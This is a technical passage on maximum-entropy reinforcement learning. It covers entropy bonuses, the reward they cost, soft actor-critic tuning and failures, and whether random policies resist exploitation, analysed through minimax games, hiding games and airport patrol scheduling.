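$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\max_a Q(a)}{\sigma}\Big) \;\le\; \sum_a \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(a)}{\sigma}\Big) \;\le\; n\exp\!\Big(\frac{\max_a Q(a)}{\sigma}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by σ gives

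$$\max_a Q(a) \;\le\; V \;\le\; \max_a Q(a) + \sigma\ln n.$$

Mahajan and Seymour quote this inequality for σ = 1 alongside a soft value that weights each action by a reference policy. The weighted version has different bounds because an average cannot exceed the maximum. With a uniform reference policy, the soft value lies between $\max Q - \sigma\ln n$ and $\max Q$.

A similar argument limits the reward that the agent gives up. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected discounted reward, without any bonus, and $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ its expected discounted entropy. The soft-optimal policy $\pi_\sigma$ maximizes $J + \sigma\mathcal{H}$, so it scores at least as well on that objective as the best deterministic policy $\pi^*$, which has no entropy:

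$$J(\pi_\sigma) + \sigma\mathcal{H}(\pi_\sigma) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*).$$

The lost reward is therefore no larger than the entropy bonus that the agent collects. Since entropy is at most $\ln n$ per step,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_\sigma) \;\le\; \sigma\mathcal{H}(\pi_\sigma) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma\ln n}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the one-state loop at σ = 0.5, the soft policy's loss of 1.19 is smaller than its entropy bonus of 1.83 and well below the general bound of 3.47. The table gives the same comparison for other values of σ.

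| σ | Probability of the better action | Entropy per step (nats) | Reward earned | Reward lost | Loss the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 10.00 | 0.0005 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 9.82 | 0.18 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 8.81 | 1.19 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 7.31 | 2.69 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 0.562 | 0.685 | 5.62 | 4.38 | 27.73 |

At σ = 4 the bound is useless, because even a coin toss would lose only 5. At small σ it is far too loose, because it shrinks in proportion to σ, while the actual loss here, $10/(1+e^{1/\sigma})$, shrinks exponentially in 1/σ. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/σ for all discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, with an exponent that depends on the problem. They also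 prove a nearly matching lower bound.

The exponential rate applies when the problem is fixed and σ shrinks. For a fixed σ, some problems still have a loss proportional to σ. With two actions, the loss per step is greatest, at about 0.28σ, when the gap between them is about 1.28σ. The loss is smaller at much larger gaps because the agent rarely takes the worse action, and at much smaller gaps because the worse action is nearly as good.

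### Where the randomness goes

The Boltzmann policy is most random where choosing a worse action loses little value. It chooses tied actions with equal probability at any σ, but when one action's value exceeds the others by several σ, it almost always chooses that action. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* presents this as an advantage over forcing the same entropy in every state, since the agent can vary its actions where the best one is uncertain and act almost deterministically where one is clearly better.

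However, the states where actions are nearly tied are not necessarily the ones where an opponent gains by predicting the agent. Suppose a van carrying cash chooses first between two identical lanes and later between two bridges, and the faster bridge is worth 1 more. A robber can wait at either bridge, and knowing the lane doesn't help him. At σ = 0.25, the van's choice of lane has 0.693 nats of entropy and its choice of bridge has 0.090. Nearly nine-tenths of the entropy comes from the choice of lane, and a robber who waits at the faster bridge still meets the van 98% of the time.

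Raising σ to 4 would lower that figure to 56%, but the same σ applies to every other decision the van makes. An action worth 4 less than the best one, such as a dangerous manoeuvre, would be 37% as likely to be chosen as the best one. Training against a robber would change the values of the bridges, but the values a van learns on safe roads don't reflect the risk of being predictable.

Copying an action also raises its total probability, as in the branching example when B's single action became four. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and σ = 0.5, adding a copy of the worse action reduces the probability of the better one from 0.881 to 0.787. With eight copies of the worse action in total, the agent takes it more often than the better one. In general, $k$ copies of an action have the same combined probability as a single action worth $\sigma\ln k$ more.

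With two copies of the worse action, the policy has an entropy of 0.666 nats, but an opponent who only cares about the outcome faces 0.518 nats of uncertainty. A designer who knows which actions are copies can correct for this with a KL penalty toward a reference policy. If the reference policy gives 0.5 to the better action and 0.25 to each copy, the better action's probability returns to 0.881.

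With continuous actions, the width of a range of equally good actions has the same effect as the number of copies. A range ten times as wide, which lets the agent make errors ten times as large, adds σ ln 10, or about 2.3σ, to a state's soft value. The agent can therefore favor a state where its actions make no difference.

### Entropy as a constraint

Instead of choosing σ directly, a designer can ask for the most reward that is possible with an average entropy of at least $\bar H$. The Lagrangian of this problem is

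$$J(\pi) + \sigma\big(H(\pi)-\bar H\big),$$

so the solution is again the soft-optimal policy, and σ is the multiplier on the constraint. Asking instead for the most entropy at a given level of reward leads to the same family of policies, with 1/σ as the multiplier on reward.

The multiplier σ is the rate at which expected reward falls as the required entropy rises. Suppose that the two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the designer requires 0.50 nats of entropy. The agent must then take the better action with probability 0.8, which corresponds to σ = 1/ln 4 = 0.72. Raising the requirement by 0.01 nats would lower expected reward by about 0.0072. Fixing the entropy also makes the policy independent of the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the policy would stay the same and σ would rise to 7.2.

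*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* uses this formulation to tune σ automatically. After each update to the policy, the algorithm estimates the average entropy over a batch of states and adjusts σ by a small step:

$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma - \eta\big(H(\pi)-\bar H\big).$$

σ rises when the policy is less random than the target and falls when it is more random. The theory behind the method assumes a convex problem, which does not hold for neural networks, but the method worked well on all the simulated tasks in the paper without separate tuning for each one. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) describes such per-task tuning as critical but time-consuming.

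The designer still has to choose a target entropy, which is usually −1 nat per action dimension. This gives −6 for a simulated running robot with six controls and −18 for the 18 parameters in the underwater-vehicle paper. If each control ranges from −1 to 1, a uniform distribution with an entropy of −1 nat covers an interval of width 0.37, about 18% of the range.

This rule does not depend on what an opponent could exploit. The constraint applies to the average over states, so an agent can satisfy it with randomness that doesn't matter to any opponent. The cash van could meet a target of 0.39 nats per decision at σ = 0.25 and still be almost certain to use the faster bridge.

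### Annealing and deterministic deployment

Annealing means lowering σ as training proceeds, so the agent explores widely at first and exploits what it has learned later. Fox and colleagues' G-learning works this way. *Careful at Estimation and Bold at Exploration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses a related rule for continuous actions. The method keeps two estimates of every action value and computes a state's value as a weighted average of the lower estimates, with Boltzmann weights based on the higher ones. The higher estimates encourage exploration, and the lower ones guard against overestimation. The paper proves that the action values converge to the ordinary optimal ones if the equivalent of σ shrinks to zero.

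Because of the exponential rate that Müller and Cayci found, the loss becomes negligible before σ gets very small. In the one-state loop, halving σ from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the loss from 1.19 to 0.18, and halving σ again reduces the loss to 0.003. By then the agent takes the better action more than 99.9% of the time, so it is no longer unpredictable.

Reinforcement learning of language models uses entropy terms mainly for exploration. During training, a model samples several answers to a question and learns from the differences in their rewards. If it becomes too confident early on, the answers are nearly identical and it has little to learn from, so some developers add an entropy bonus to keep them varied. The bonus has to be small because most possible next words are wrong. With 100,000 equally bad options and one good one, the good one gets half the probability only when it is worth 11.5σ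 more than the others. The bonus serves this purpose even when there is no opponent, and developers can remove it after training.

A simpler way to remove randomness is to deploy a deterministic version of the trained policy, as Haarnoja and colleagues recommend for soft actor-critic. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* reports soft actor-critic scores from this version, so they measure a policy that does not act randomly. The deterministic policy may keep some benefits of training with randomness, such as having learned to recover from unusual positions, but it loses any protection that came from being unpredictable.

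The deterministic version can also lose reward because of the entropy bonus, even though it no longer acts randomly. In the one-state loop, always taking the action with the higher soft value earns the full 10. But in the original branching example at σ = 0.5, branch A has the higher soft value and the lower reward. The deterministic version always takes A and earns 1, while the stochastic policy earns 1.20 on average. A's soft value is higher because it includes a bonus for choosing randomly among the four actions behind A, which the deterministic version doesn't do.

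### When the entropy term causes failure

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, study a continuous version of this problem. In their toy example, every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other first action leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second action within 0.1 of zero earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The best policy is to enter the good state and then aim for zero.

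Zhang and colleagues set σ = 1 and γ = 0.99. Only a tenth of the action range is acceptable in the good state, so its soft value before discounting is about $\ln(0.2e^{1}) = -0.61$, while the bad state's is $\ln(2e^{-1}) = -0.31$. The agent therefore prefers the bad state, even though the reward there is always worse. If we ignore the negligible contribution of the −20 outcomes, the two values are equal when $2 = \sigma\ln 10$, at σ = 0.87, and the agent prefers the good state when σ is lower.

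The exact Boltzmann policy would choose the bad state only about 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic sent almost every trajectory there because the single peak of its Gaussian policy settled in the middle of the bad half. A slight preference in the soft values thus became a nearly deterministic mistake. The PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm, run without an entropy bonus, learned the correct choice.

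A smaller σ does not rule out this kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues show that, for any σ, the bad state's reward can be chosen so that the soft-optimal policy prefers that state while the ordinary optimal policy does not. They also prove a more general result for continuous actions by inserting new states between a chosen state and its successors. In each new state, one range of actions continues as before and another leads to a dead end. Adjusting the widths of these ranges and the reward at the dead end can make the soft-optimal policy at the chosen state follow any distribution, while the ordinary optimal policy stays the same. Doing this at every state can reduce the soft-optimal policy's reward to that of the worst policy in the original problem.

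The earlier bound on lost reward does not prevent this, because it assumes a finite number of actions. With continuous actions, a deterministic policy has entropy of minus infinity, so the comparison behind the bound no longer holds. The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not that they are common.

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared soft actor-critic (with σ fixed at 0.2) with PPO on six control tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. It learned quickly with a simplified quadrotor but always failed when it had to control all four rotors independently, while PPO succeeded.

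The first three tasks have moments when only a narrow range of actions avoids failure. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, the soft values were higher for steering further away, because the policy was highly random in the states that followed. A second set of values, trained on the same experience without the entropy term, was higher for the few actions that would bring the vehicle back. In the task with the wall, the entropy term helped for a similar reason. PPO stopped exploring and got stuck in front of the wall, where it was already close to the goal, while soft actor-critic found the way around.

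The two algorithms differ in more than their use of entropy, so the comparison alone does not show that entropy caused the failures. Better evidence comes from a modified version of soft actor-critic that learned both soft and ordinary values and used the ordinary ones wherever the two differed strongly. This corrected most of the bad behaviour on the vehicle and the quadrotor. Zhang and colleagues present the modified version as a diagnostic tool, because it is unrealistic to measure the difference reliably when actions have many dimensions. Tuning σ automatically helped on some, but not all, of the tasks where soft actor-critic had failed, and it never outperformed PPO on those tasks. This is consistent with their explanation, because a single σ cannot make the agent precise at critical moments and random elsewhere if the soft values at those moments are misleading.

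### Training for predictability

Some designers want the opposite of an unpredictable agent. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, argue that people and other robots find it hard to work safely around a robot whose movements they cannot anticipate. Their method rewards the agent for being predictable:

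$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big] - k\,\bar h(\pi).$$

Here $\bar h(\pi)$ is the entropy rate, the long-run average uncertainty about the next state given the current one, and $k$ sets the weight on predictability.

Unlike policy entropy, the entropy rate measures how unpredictable the agent's states are to an observer. If four actions all lead to the same next state, choosing among them uniformly at random adds ln 4 nats to the policy's entropy but nothing to the entropy rate. An agent with a deterministic policy can still be hard to predict if its actions have random outcomes, as when it slips on ice.

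The entropy rate is difficult to optimise directly, because the uncertainty in each state depends on the whole policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead use the uncertainty about the next state once the agent has chosen its action, and estimate it from a learned model of the environment. This substitute never exceeds the true entropy rate and equals it for deterministic policies. They prove that some deterministic policy minimises the substitute, and that any such policy also minimises the true entropy rate. In robotics and driving tasks, they report that their agents were much more predictable and earned nearly optimal rewards, though they do not claim that predictability is always desirable.

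They also cite earlier work that maximises the entropy rate to make agents unpredictable. This objective is closer than policy entropy to what an agent facing an observant opponent needs, because randomness that leaves the agent's path unchanged does not increase the entropy rate. However, the earlier methods require a complete model of the environment, whereas soft Q-learning can learn from experience alone. Even the entropy rate would count the cash van's choice of lane as much as its choice of bridge if the lane were part of the state.

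## The argument that random behaviour is harder to exploit

A robot that works alongside people should be easy to anticipate, but a van that carries cash past robbers should not. Eysenbach and Levine expect stochastic policies to be the most robust "because they are harder to exploit", and Shen and How write that maximum-entropy learning "minimizes the exploitability" of a policy by making its actions less predictable. Getting from an entropy bonus to low exploitability takes four premises:

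1. The adversary gains by predicting the agent's action.
2. An adversary can predict a deterministic policy.
3. A stochastic policy hides the next action even from an adversary who knows the policy.
4. An entropy bonus produces the right randomness.

The reasoning is older than soft-Q learning. *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006) proposed randomising patrols so that terrorists or saboteurs could not exploit a schedule they had learned. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) applies the same reasoning to routes through a network, where a deterministic policy is totally predictable and randomness makes interception harder. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) adds an entropy reward to make a process less predictable to an outside observer.

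### Rock-paper-scissors, the minimax theorem and the hiding game

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the argument with rock-paper-scissors. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed. A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 earns 0 on average, even against an opponent who knows these probabilities, because every reply wins, loses and draws equally often.

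John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 extends this result to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. If $u(\pi,o)$ is the agent's expected payoff and both players may randomise, then

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{o} u(\pi,o) \;=\; \min_{o}\max_{\pi} u(\pi,o).$$

On the left, the agent commits to a strategy and the opponent replies to it, while on the right the order is reversed. Going first is never an advantage in a zero-sum game, so the left side cannot exceed the right. With deterministic strategies it is often smaller. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the left side would be −1 and the right side 1. Allowing randomised strategies makes the two sides equal, so an agent that plays its minimax strategy could publish its probabilities without lowering its guaranteed expected payoff.

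The theorem is the strongest support for the argument, but it guarantees only that at least one strategy has this property. A player who chooses rock with probability 0.8 and the other two moves with probability 0.1 each is also random, but loses an average of 0.7 per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors happens to be uniform. The hiding game is less symmetrical. An opponent hides in L or R, and the agent searches one of them. The agent earns 4 for finding the opponent in L, 1 for finding the opponent in R, and 0 for searching the wrong place. The opponent loses whatever the agent gains.

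If the agent searches L with probability $p$, it earns $4p$ on average when the opponent hides in L and $1-p$ when the opponent hides in R. An opponent who knows $p$ hides wherever the agent earns less. The agent's guaranteed average is therefore highest when $4p = 1-p$, at $p = 0.2$, which guarantees 0.8. The opponent can also hold the agent to 0.8 by hiding in L with probability 0.2, since searching either place then earns 0.8 on average. The value of the game is therefore 0.8, and the two guarantees match, as the theorem requires.

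### Whether the adversary gains from a correct prediction

An opponent who does not adapt makes no use of predictions, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which randomizing gives no advantage. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time, choosing paper every round earns 0.25 per round on average, while the uniform strategy earns 0. In the hiding game, against an opponent who hides evenly between the two places, an agent earns 2 per round by always searching L and 0.8 by playing the minimax strategy. The minimax strategy therefore gives up 1.2 per round in exchange for protection against an opponent who adapts.

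Even a hostile opponent may be unable to use a correct prediction. Suppose the agent in the hiding game can also switch on a camera that covers both places and earns 0.9 wherever the opponent hides. Using the camera every time is now the minimax strategy, and the opponent can't reduce the agent's payoff despite knowing what it will do. Choosing evenly among the camera and the two searches would lower the agent's guaranteed average payoff from 0.9 to 0.63.

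In games that are not zero-sum, the agent may even benefit when the other player predicts it correctly. In a passage that a blog reproduced as *Randomization of threats and promises* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling argues that players in a zero-sum game randomise to keep the adversary from anticipating their play, but that randomisation mainly serves other purposes when the players share some interests.

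*Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes software that schedules police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport. It gives an example in which a leader chooses a strategy, and a follower observes it and replies. In each cell, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
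| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Action A earns the leader more than B whatever the follower does. If the players move simultaneously, the follower expects A and plays C, so the leader earns 2. If the leader instead openly commits to choosing between A and B with a fair coin, the follower expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so it chooses D and the leader earns 3.5 on average. The leader gains because the follower knows the leader's probabilities.

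Pita and colleagues model airport security as a non-zero-sum game, since an attacker may value publicity even if the police catch him. In their simulations with two checkpoints, one of the two types of attacker chose not to attack. Such deterrence works only if the attacker has a fairly accurate idea of the risk.

An attacker who can repeat an attack until it works also has less need to predict the agent's actions. The argument for unpredictability is therefore strongest when the players' interests conflict, the opponent's best reply depends on the agent's action, and the opponent gets few attempts.

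### What the opponent knows

Whether an opponent can predict a policy depends on what the opponent knows. The table gives the agent's average payoff in the hiding game against opponents with different knowledge.

| What the opponent knows | Always search L | Uniform policy | Minimax strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it hides evenly | 2 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| The policy | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The action, before it replies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

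An opponent who knows nothing about the agent cannot exploit a deterministic policy except by luck. However, an opponent who knows the payoffs may be able to guess the policy. Always searching the more valuable place is an obvious plan that an opponent could anticipate without having watched the agent. Schelling describes randomisation as a defence against both this sort of deduction and habits an adversary might notice.

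An opponent who has seen the agent's past behaviour can quickly exploit a deterministic policy. One search is enough to suggest that an agent always looks in L, and a few more make it nearly certain. More complicated patterns may not take much longer to learn. Before the airport police adopted the software, they alternated their checkpoints, so a checkpoint that was active one day was inactive the next. An observer could learn this pattern in a few days.

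An attacker takes longer to learn a stochastic policy than a deterministic one. Pita and colleagues recorded how often the police used each of five checkpoints during the same shift over two weeks. The police did not use checkpoint 4 in the first week, but it accounted for 14% of all checkpoint use in the second. An attacker who relied on the first week's record would have concluded that checkpoint 4 was never active.

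But randomness only delays this kind of learning. If an agent searches L with probability 0.818, an estimate from 100 searches will typically be within about 0.04 of the true figure. The opponent doesn't need that much precision, because hiding in R is the better reply whenever the probability is above 0.2. An opponent who observes enough searches ends up in the same position as one who knows the policy.

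A stochastic policy hides the agent's next action even from an opponent who knows the policy. Paruchuri and colleagues design for this case, assuming that the adversary has learned or stolen the policy and can also estimate the agent's current state. How much the policy hides depends on its probabilities. A robber who knows that a cash van takes the faster bridge 98% of the time can't be certain of its route, but that uncertainty gives the van little protection.

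Although its randomness hides the next action, a Boltzmann policy also reveals information about the agent's reward. A deterministic policy shows only which action the agent prefers, but the ratio of two Boltzmann probabilities, together with σ, gives the difference between the actions' soft values. Someone who knows the van's policy and its σ could therefore estimate how much delay at one bridge would send it to the other. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) proves that if two reward functions lead to the same maximum-entropy policy, even with different weights on reward, they rank all policies in the same order.

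An opponent who sees the agent's action before replying does not need to predict it, however random the policy is. If the opponent in the hiding game could watch the agent set off towards one place and then hide in the other, the agent would earn 0 whatever probabilities it used. In one of Shen and How's checkpoint tests, the hostile stranger sees the signal the agent has just sent, and the agent's current belief about the stranger, before deciding whether to approach. Randomness can hide only the agent's later signals from the stranger.

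### A deterministic rule with a secret seed

The distinction between deterministic and stochastic policies also becomes less clear when a computer runs them. Software usually makes random choices with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The seed and the number of earlier draws determine each new draw, so for anyone who has the seed and the program, the agent follows a deterministic rule and its next action has zero entropy.

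An opponent without the seed, however, cannot predict the agent's choices if the generator is strong enough for cryptography, because no practical method can distinguish its output from real coin tosses. In the hiding game, an agent that used such a generator to search L with probability 0.2 would still earn about 0.8 against an opponent who knew everything except the seed, even though the agent's rule is deterministic.

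How predictable an action is to an opponent depends on the uncertainty that remains given what the opponent knows. The entropy in the soft-Q objective instead measures the uncertainty given the state the agent observes. These differ if the opponent has the random seed, which can make even a stochastic policy predictable. They also differ if the agent's choice depends on something the opponent cannot observe, in which case the opponent may be unable to predict even a deterministic policy.

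The agent also has to keep its seed secret and can't safely reuse it. If the agent restarts the same sequence in every episode, an opponent who recorded the first episode can predict the second exactly.

The airport schedules work similarly. The software computes a probability for each combination of checkpoints, draws a schedule from these probabilities, and saves it for the police. An attacker can learn at most the probabilities by watching the airport for months, but would know where every checkpoint will be after obtaining the saved schedule. Officers can also force or forbid particular checkpoints. Frequent changes would undo the computed probabilities, so the software warns officers when a change conflicts strongly with them.

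*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* gives a more general account of how randomness and secrecy combine. In its model, each player has a private belief about the chance that the opponent has found out their mixed strategy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their actions. Under mild conditions, such players can reproduce the behaviour of an ordinary equilibrium almost exactly, even though nearly every one of them has a single best choice. The paper therefore interprets a mixed strategy partly as deliberate randomisation and partly as the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player will use. Some deliberate randomisation is still necessary where the best replies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

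### Whether an entropy bonus produces the right randomness

Soft-Q learning needs values for the two searches in the hiding game, and these depend on where the opponent hides. Suppose the designer has no information and assumes that the opponent hides evenly. Searching L is then worth 2 on average and searching R is worth 0.5, so the Boltzmann policy searches L with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5/\sigma}}.$$

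The table compares this policy with the alternatives. The guaranteed payoff is what the agent earns against an opponent who knows the policy and replies as well as possible.

| Policy | Probability of searching L | Entropy (nats) | Payoff if the opponent hides evenly | Guaranteed payoff | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search L | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Boltzmann, σ = 0.25 | 0.998 | 0.017 | 2.00 | 0.0025 | 0.80 |
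| Boltzmann, σ = 1 | 0.818 | 0.475 | 1.73 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Boltzmann, σ = 4 | 0.593 | 0.676 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Minimax | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Every random policy in the table guarantees more than the deterministic one, so the intuition that randomness helps is correct here, but at σ = 0.25 the improvement is only 0.0025. Raising σ increases the guarantee, but never above 0.5. The minimax strategy mostly searches the less valuable place, because an opponent who wants to limit their losses will hide there. A Boltzmann policy always gives more probability to the action with the higher value, so with these values no σ can make the agent search the less valuable place more than half the time.

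A better model of the opponent does not solve the problem. Suppose the designer correctly assumes that the opponent plays its own minimax strategy and hides in L with probability 0.2. Both searches then have an expected payoff of 0.8, so the Boltzmann policy chooses each with equal probability at every positive σ and guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5.

The underlying reason is that the two methods set the probabilities in different ways. A Boltzmann policy sets them from the agent's own action values. The minimax strategy in this game sets them so that the opponent has nothing to gain by choosing one hiding place over the other. At σ = 0.25, the Boltzmann policy would match the minimax strategy only if the designer assumed that the opponent hides in L with probability 0.131. At σ = 0.5 the required figure is 0.061. A designer would have no reason to choose these figures without already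 knowing the answer. (If the opponent also adapts during training, the agent's estimates change along with its policy, which leads to a different solution.)

A policy's entropy therefore doesn't determine its exploitability. Searching L with probability 0.2 and searching it with probability 0.8 both have an entropy of 0.500 nats, but the first has an exploitability of 0 and the second 0.6. The uniform policy has the highest possible entropy and an exploitability of 0.3. In the version with the camera, the minimax strategy has zero entropy.

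Whether random behaviour is harder to exploit depends on the opponent's payoffs, but work on entropy maximisation often does not model an opponent. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) finds the policy with the most entropy among those that complete a specified task with a required probability. It leaves two-player games against an adversary to future research.

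### Tests of random patrols

Paruchuri and colleagues include an adversary but do not specify its aims. Their agent maximises its entropy, weighted by how often it visits each state, while keeping its expected reward above a chosen minimum. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* proves that the solutions are also soft-optimal policies, so Paruchuri and colleagues' results are directly relevant to soft-Q learning.

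The method was tested on ten randomly generated patrol problems for a drone, with 28 to 40 states each. The drone could reach maximum entropy if it accepted about half of the highest possible reward. The measure of security was the number of yes-or-no questions an adversary would need to identify the drone's action in each state, asking about the most likely action first. The average is 2.25 questions when four actions are equally likely, and 1.5 when one has probability 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. As expected, the number of questions rose with the policy's entropy.

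The number of questions measures how hard the action is to identify, but not how much harm an adversary can do with a good guess. In the hiding game, identifying the search takes exactly one question under any stochastic policy. The measure therefore gives the same score to the minimax strategy, which guarantees 0.8, and to the Boltzmann policy at σ = 0.25, which guarantees 0.0025. Requiring a minimum reward does not fix this. If the agent assumes that the opponent hides evenly and requires 90% of the best reward, the method searches L with probability 0.867 and guarantees 0.13.

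Paruchuri and colleagues allow the designer to drop the randomness requirement in states where the designer knows an adversary cannot attack. The cash van could then randomise its choice of bridge without randomising its choice of lane. But this only changes where the van randomises, and the probabilities at the bridges would still not depend on what the robber stands to gain.

Another drawback of randomness is that it also makes agents harder for their teammates to predict. In a second set of tests, two drones that could not communicate had to fire at the same side of a road to destroy a landmine, and firing at different sides carried a heavy penalty. In one case, cutting this penalty to a twelfth of its original size let the team increase its entropy by about a third while still earning at least 70% of the best reward.

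For each type of attacker, the airport software uses estimates of the damage an attack would cause, the chance of catching the attacker, and what both sides would gain or lose. It then finds the best probabilities for the police to commit to, assuming that the attacker will learn them. Milind Tambe, who co-wrote both the patrol and the airport papers, explained in Route Fifty's *There's more to randomization than just doing stuff randomly* (2008) that uniform randomisation is inferior to randomisation that weighs what each side could gain or lose.

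Pita and colleagues compared the weighted schedules with uniform ones. With one checkpoint and a 90% chance of facing the second of two types of attacker, the weighted schedule scored −1.72 and the uniform one −2.11. The difference was larger for dog patrols. On one day, three dog units with weighted schedules scored 1.37, while six with uniform schedules scored −1.47.

These scores come from the same model the software optimises, so the weighted schedule could not have scored worse than the uniform one. They show how much worse uniform randomness can do if the model is right, but not that the model describes real attackers. The police also made several arrests at checkpoints the software had scheduled, typically of people carrying weapons in their cars. Pita and colleagues point out that this was not a controlled experiment, so the schedule was not necessarily responsible.

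### When high entropy is a reasonable substitute

A defender of entropy maximisation can reply that finding the minimax strategy requires knowledge of the opponent's options and payoffs, which the designer may not have. Measuring exploitability requires the same knowledge, but anyone who knows the policy can compute its entropy. In *Coordinating Randomized Policies for Increasing Security of Agent Systems*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues maximise entropy above a minimum reward when they have no model of the adversary, and solve a game when they have a partial one.

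Shen and How add that minimax play can be too cautious. They expect an equilibrium strategy to be robust but to give up too much reward when a good model of the opponent is available. They want a policy whose performance declines gradually as the model becomes less accurate. The hiding game gives some support to this view. At σ = 1, the Boltzmann policy earns 1.73 against the opponent it expects and guarantees at least 0.18 against any opponent. No other policy with that guarantee earns more against the expected opponent. The designer can adjust σ to give up some of that reward for a higher guarantee, but in this game the guarantee never exceeds 0.5.

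The uniform policy is a good substitute for the minimax strategy when the options are nearly symmetrical. If finding the opponent in L is worth 1.2 instead of 4, the minimax strategy guarantees 0.545 and the uniform policy 0.5. If both places are worth the same, the two strategies are identical. *Information in games with finite resources* (Gale, 1955) proves that uniform randomisation is optimal in a class of games, and that a player in such a game gains nothing from knowing which strategies the opponent has available.

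High entropy can also help after the designer has decided how often to protect each target. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2018) studies attackers who watch part of a patrol and infer the rest. Suppose two guards protect four sites, and each site should have a guard half the time. The guards could toss a coin to choose between sites 1 and 2 and sites 3 and 4, but an attacker who sees a guard at site 1 then knows that sites 3 and 4 are unprotected. If the guards instead choose uniformly among all six pairs of sites, each site still has a guard half the time, but an attacker who sees a guard at site 1 faces a 1/3 chance of meeting the other guard at each remaining site. Xu and colleagues propose maximising entropy to limit this kind of leak. They prove that the computation is intractable in general, but find efficient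 algorithms for some special cases.

The substitute becomes much worse when a few options matter far more than the rest. Suppose the hiding game has ten places, with one worth 1 and the other nine worth 100 each. The opponent will usually hide in the place worth 1. The minimax strategy searches there with probability 0.917, which guarantees an expected payoff of 0.917. The uniform policy searches there with probability 0.1 and guarantees only 0.1.

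Even a rough estimate of the payoffs may be better than none. In the original hiding game, suppose L is worth 4 and R is worth 1, but the designer knows only the value of R and has to guess L's. For any guess between 1 and 7, the minimax strategy for the guessed value guarantees more than the 0.5 that the uniform policy guarantees. If the guess is 2, for example, the agent searches L with probability 1/3 and guarantees 0.67. If the guess is 8, the guarantee falls to 0.44.

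Pita and colleagues found that their schedules did not depend on precise estimates of how likely each type of attacker was. The probabilities for pairs of checkpoints hardly changed as the share of one attacker type rose from 10% to 90%. The test varied only the mix of attackers, not their payoffs, so it does not show how well the schedules would work if the payoff estimates were wrong.

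## Adversaries who change the reward

The opponent in the hiding game affects the agent only through the reward, because its hiding place decides what each search is worth. Eysenbach and Levine study this kind of adversary in general terms. In their robust-reward problem, the agent wants the policy that earns the most under the worst reward function $r'$ in a permitted set $R$:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{r'\in R}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r'(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

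Their 2019 paper proves that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning solves this problem exactly for one set of reward functions, which they call the robust set. The theorem is the most precise support for the idea that an entropy bonus protects an agent. How much protection the bonus offers depends on which reward functions are in the set.

### The theorem and its proof

The adversary chooses a probability distribution $q$ over the agent's actions in each state and adds $-\sigma\ln q(a|s)$ to the reward. Eysenbach and Levine prove the result for $\sigma = 1$, and the general version is

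$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \sigma H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\Big] \;=\; \min_q\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \sigma\ln q(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

The proof takes one line in each state:

$$-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln q(a) \;=\; H(\pi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,q) \;\ge\; H(\pi).$$

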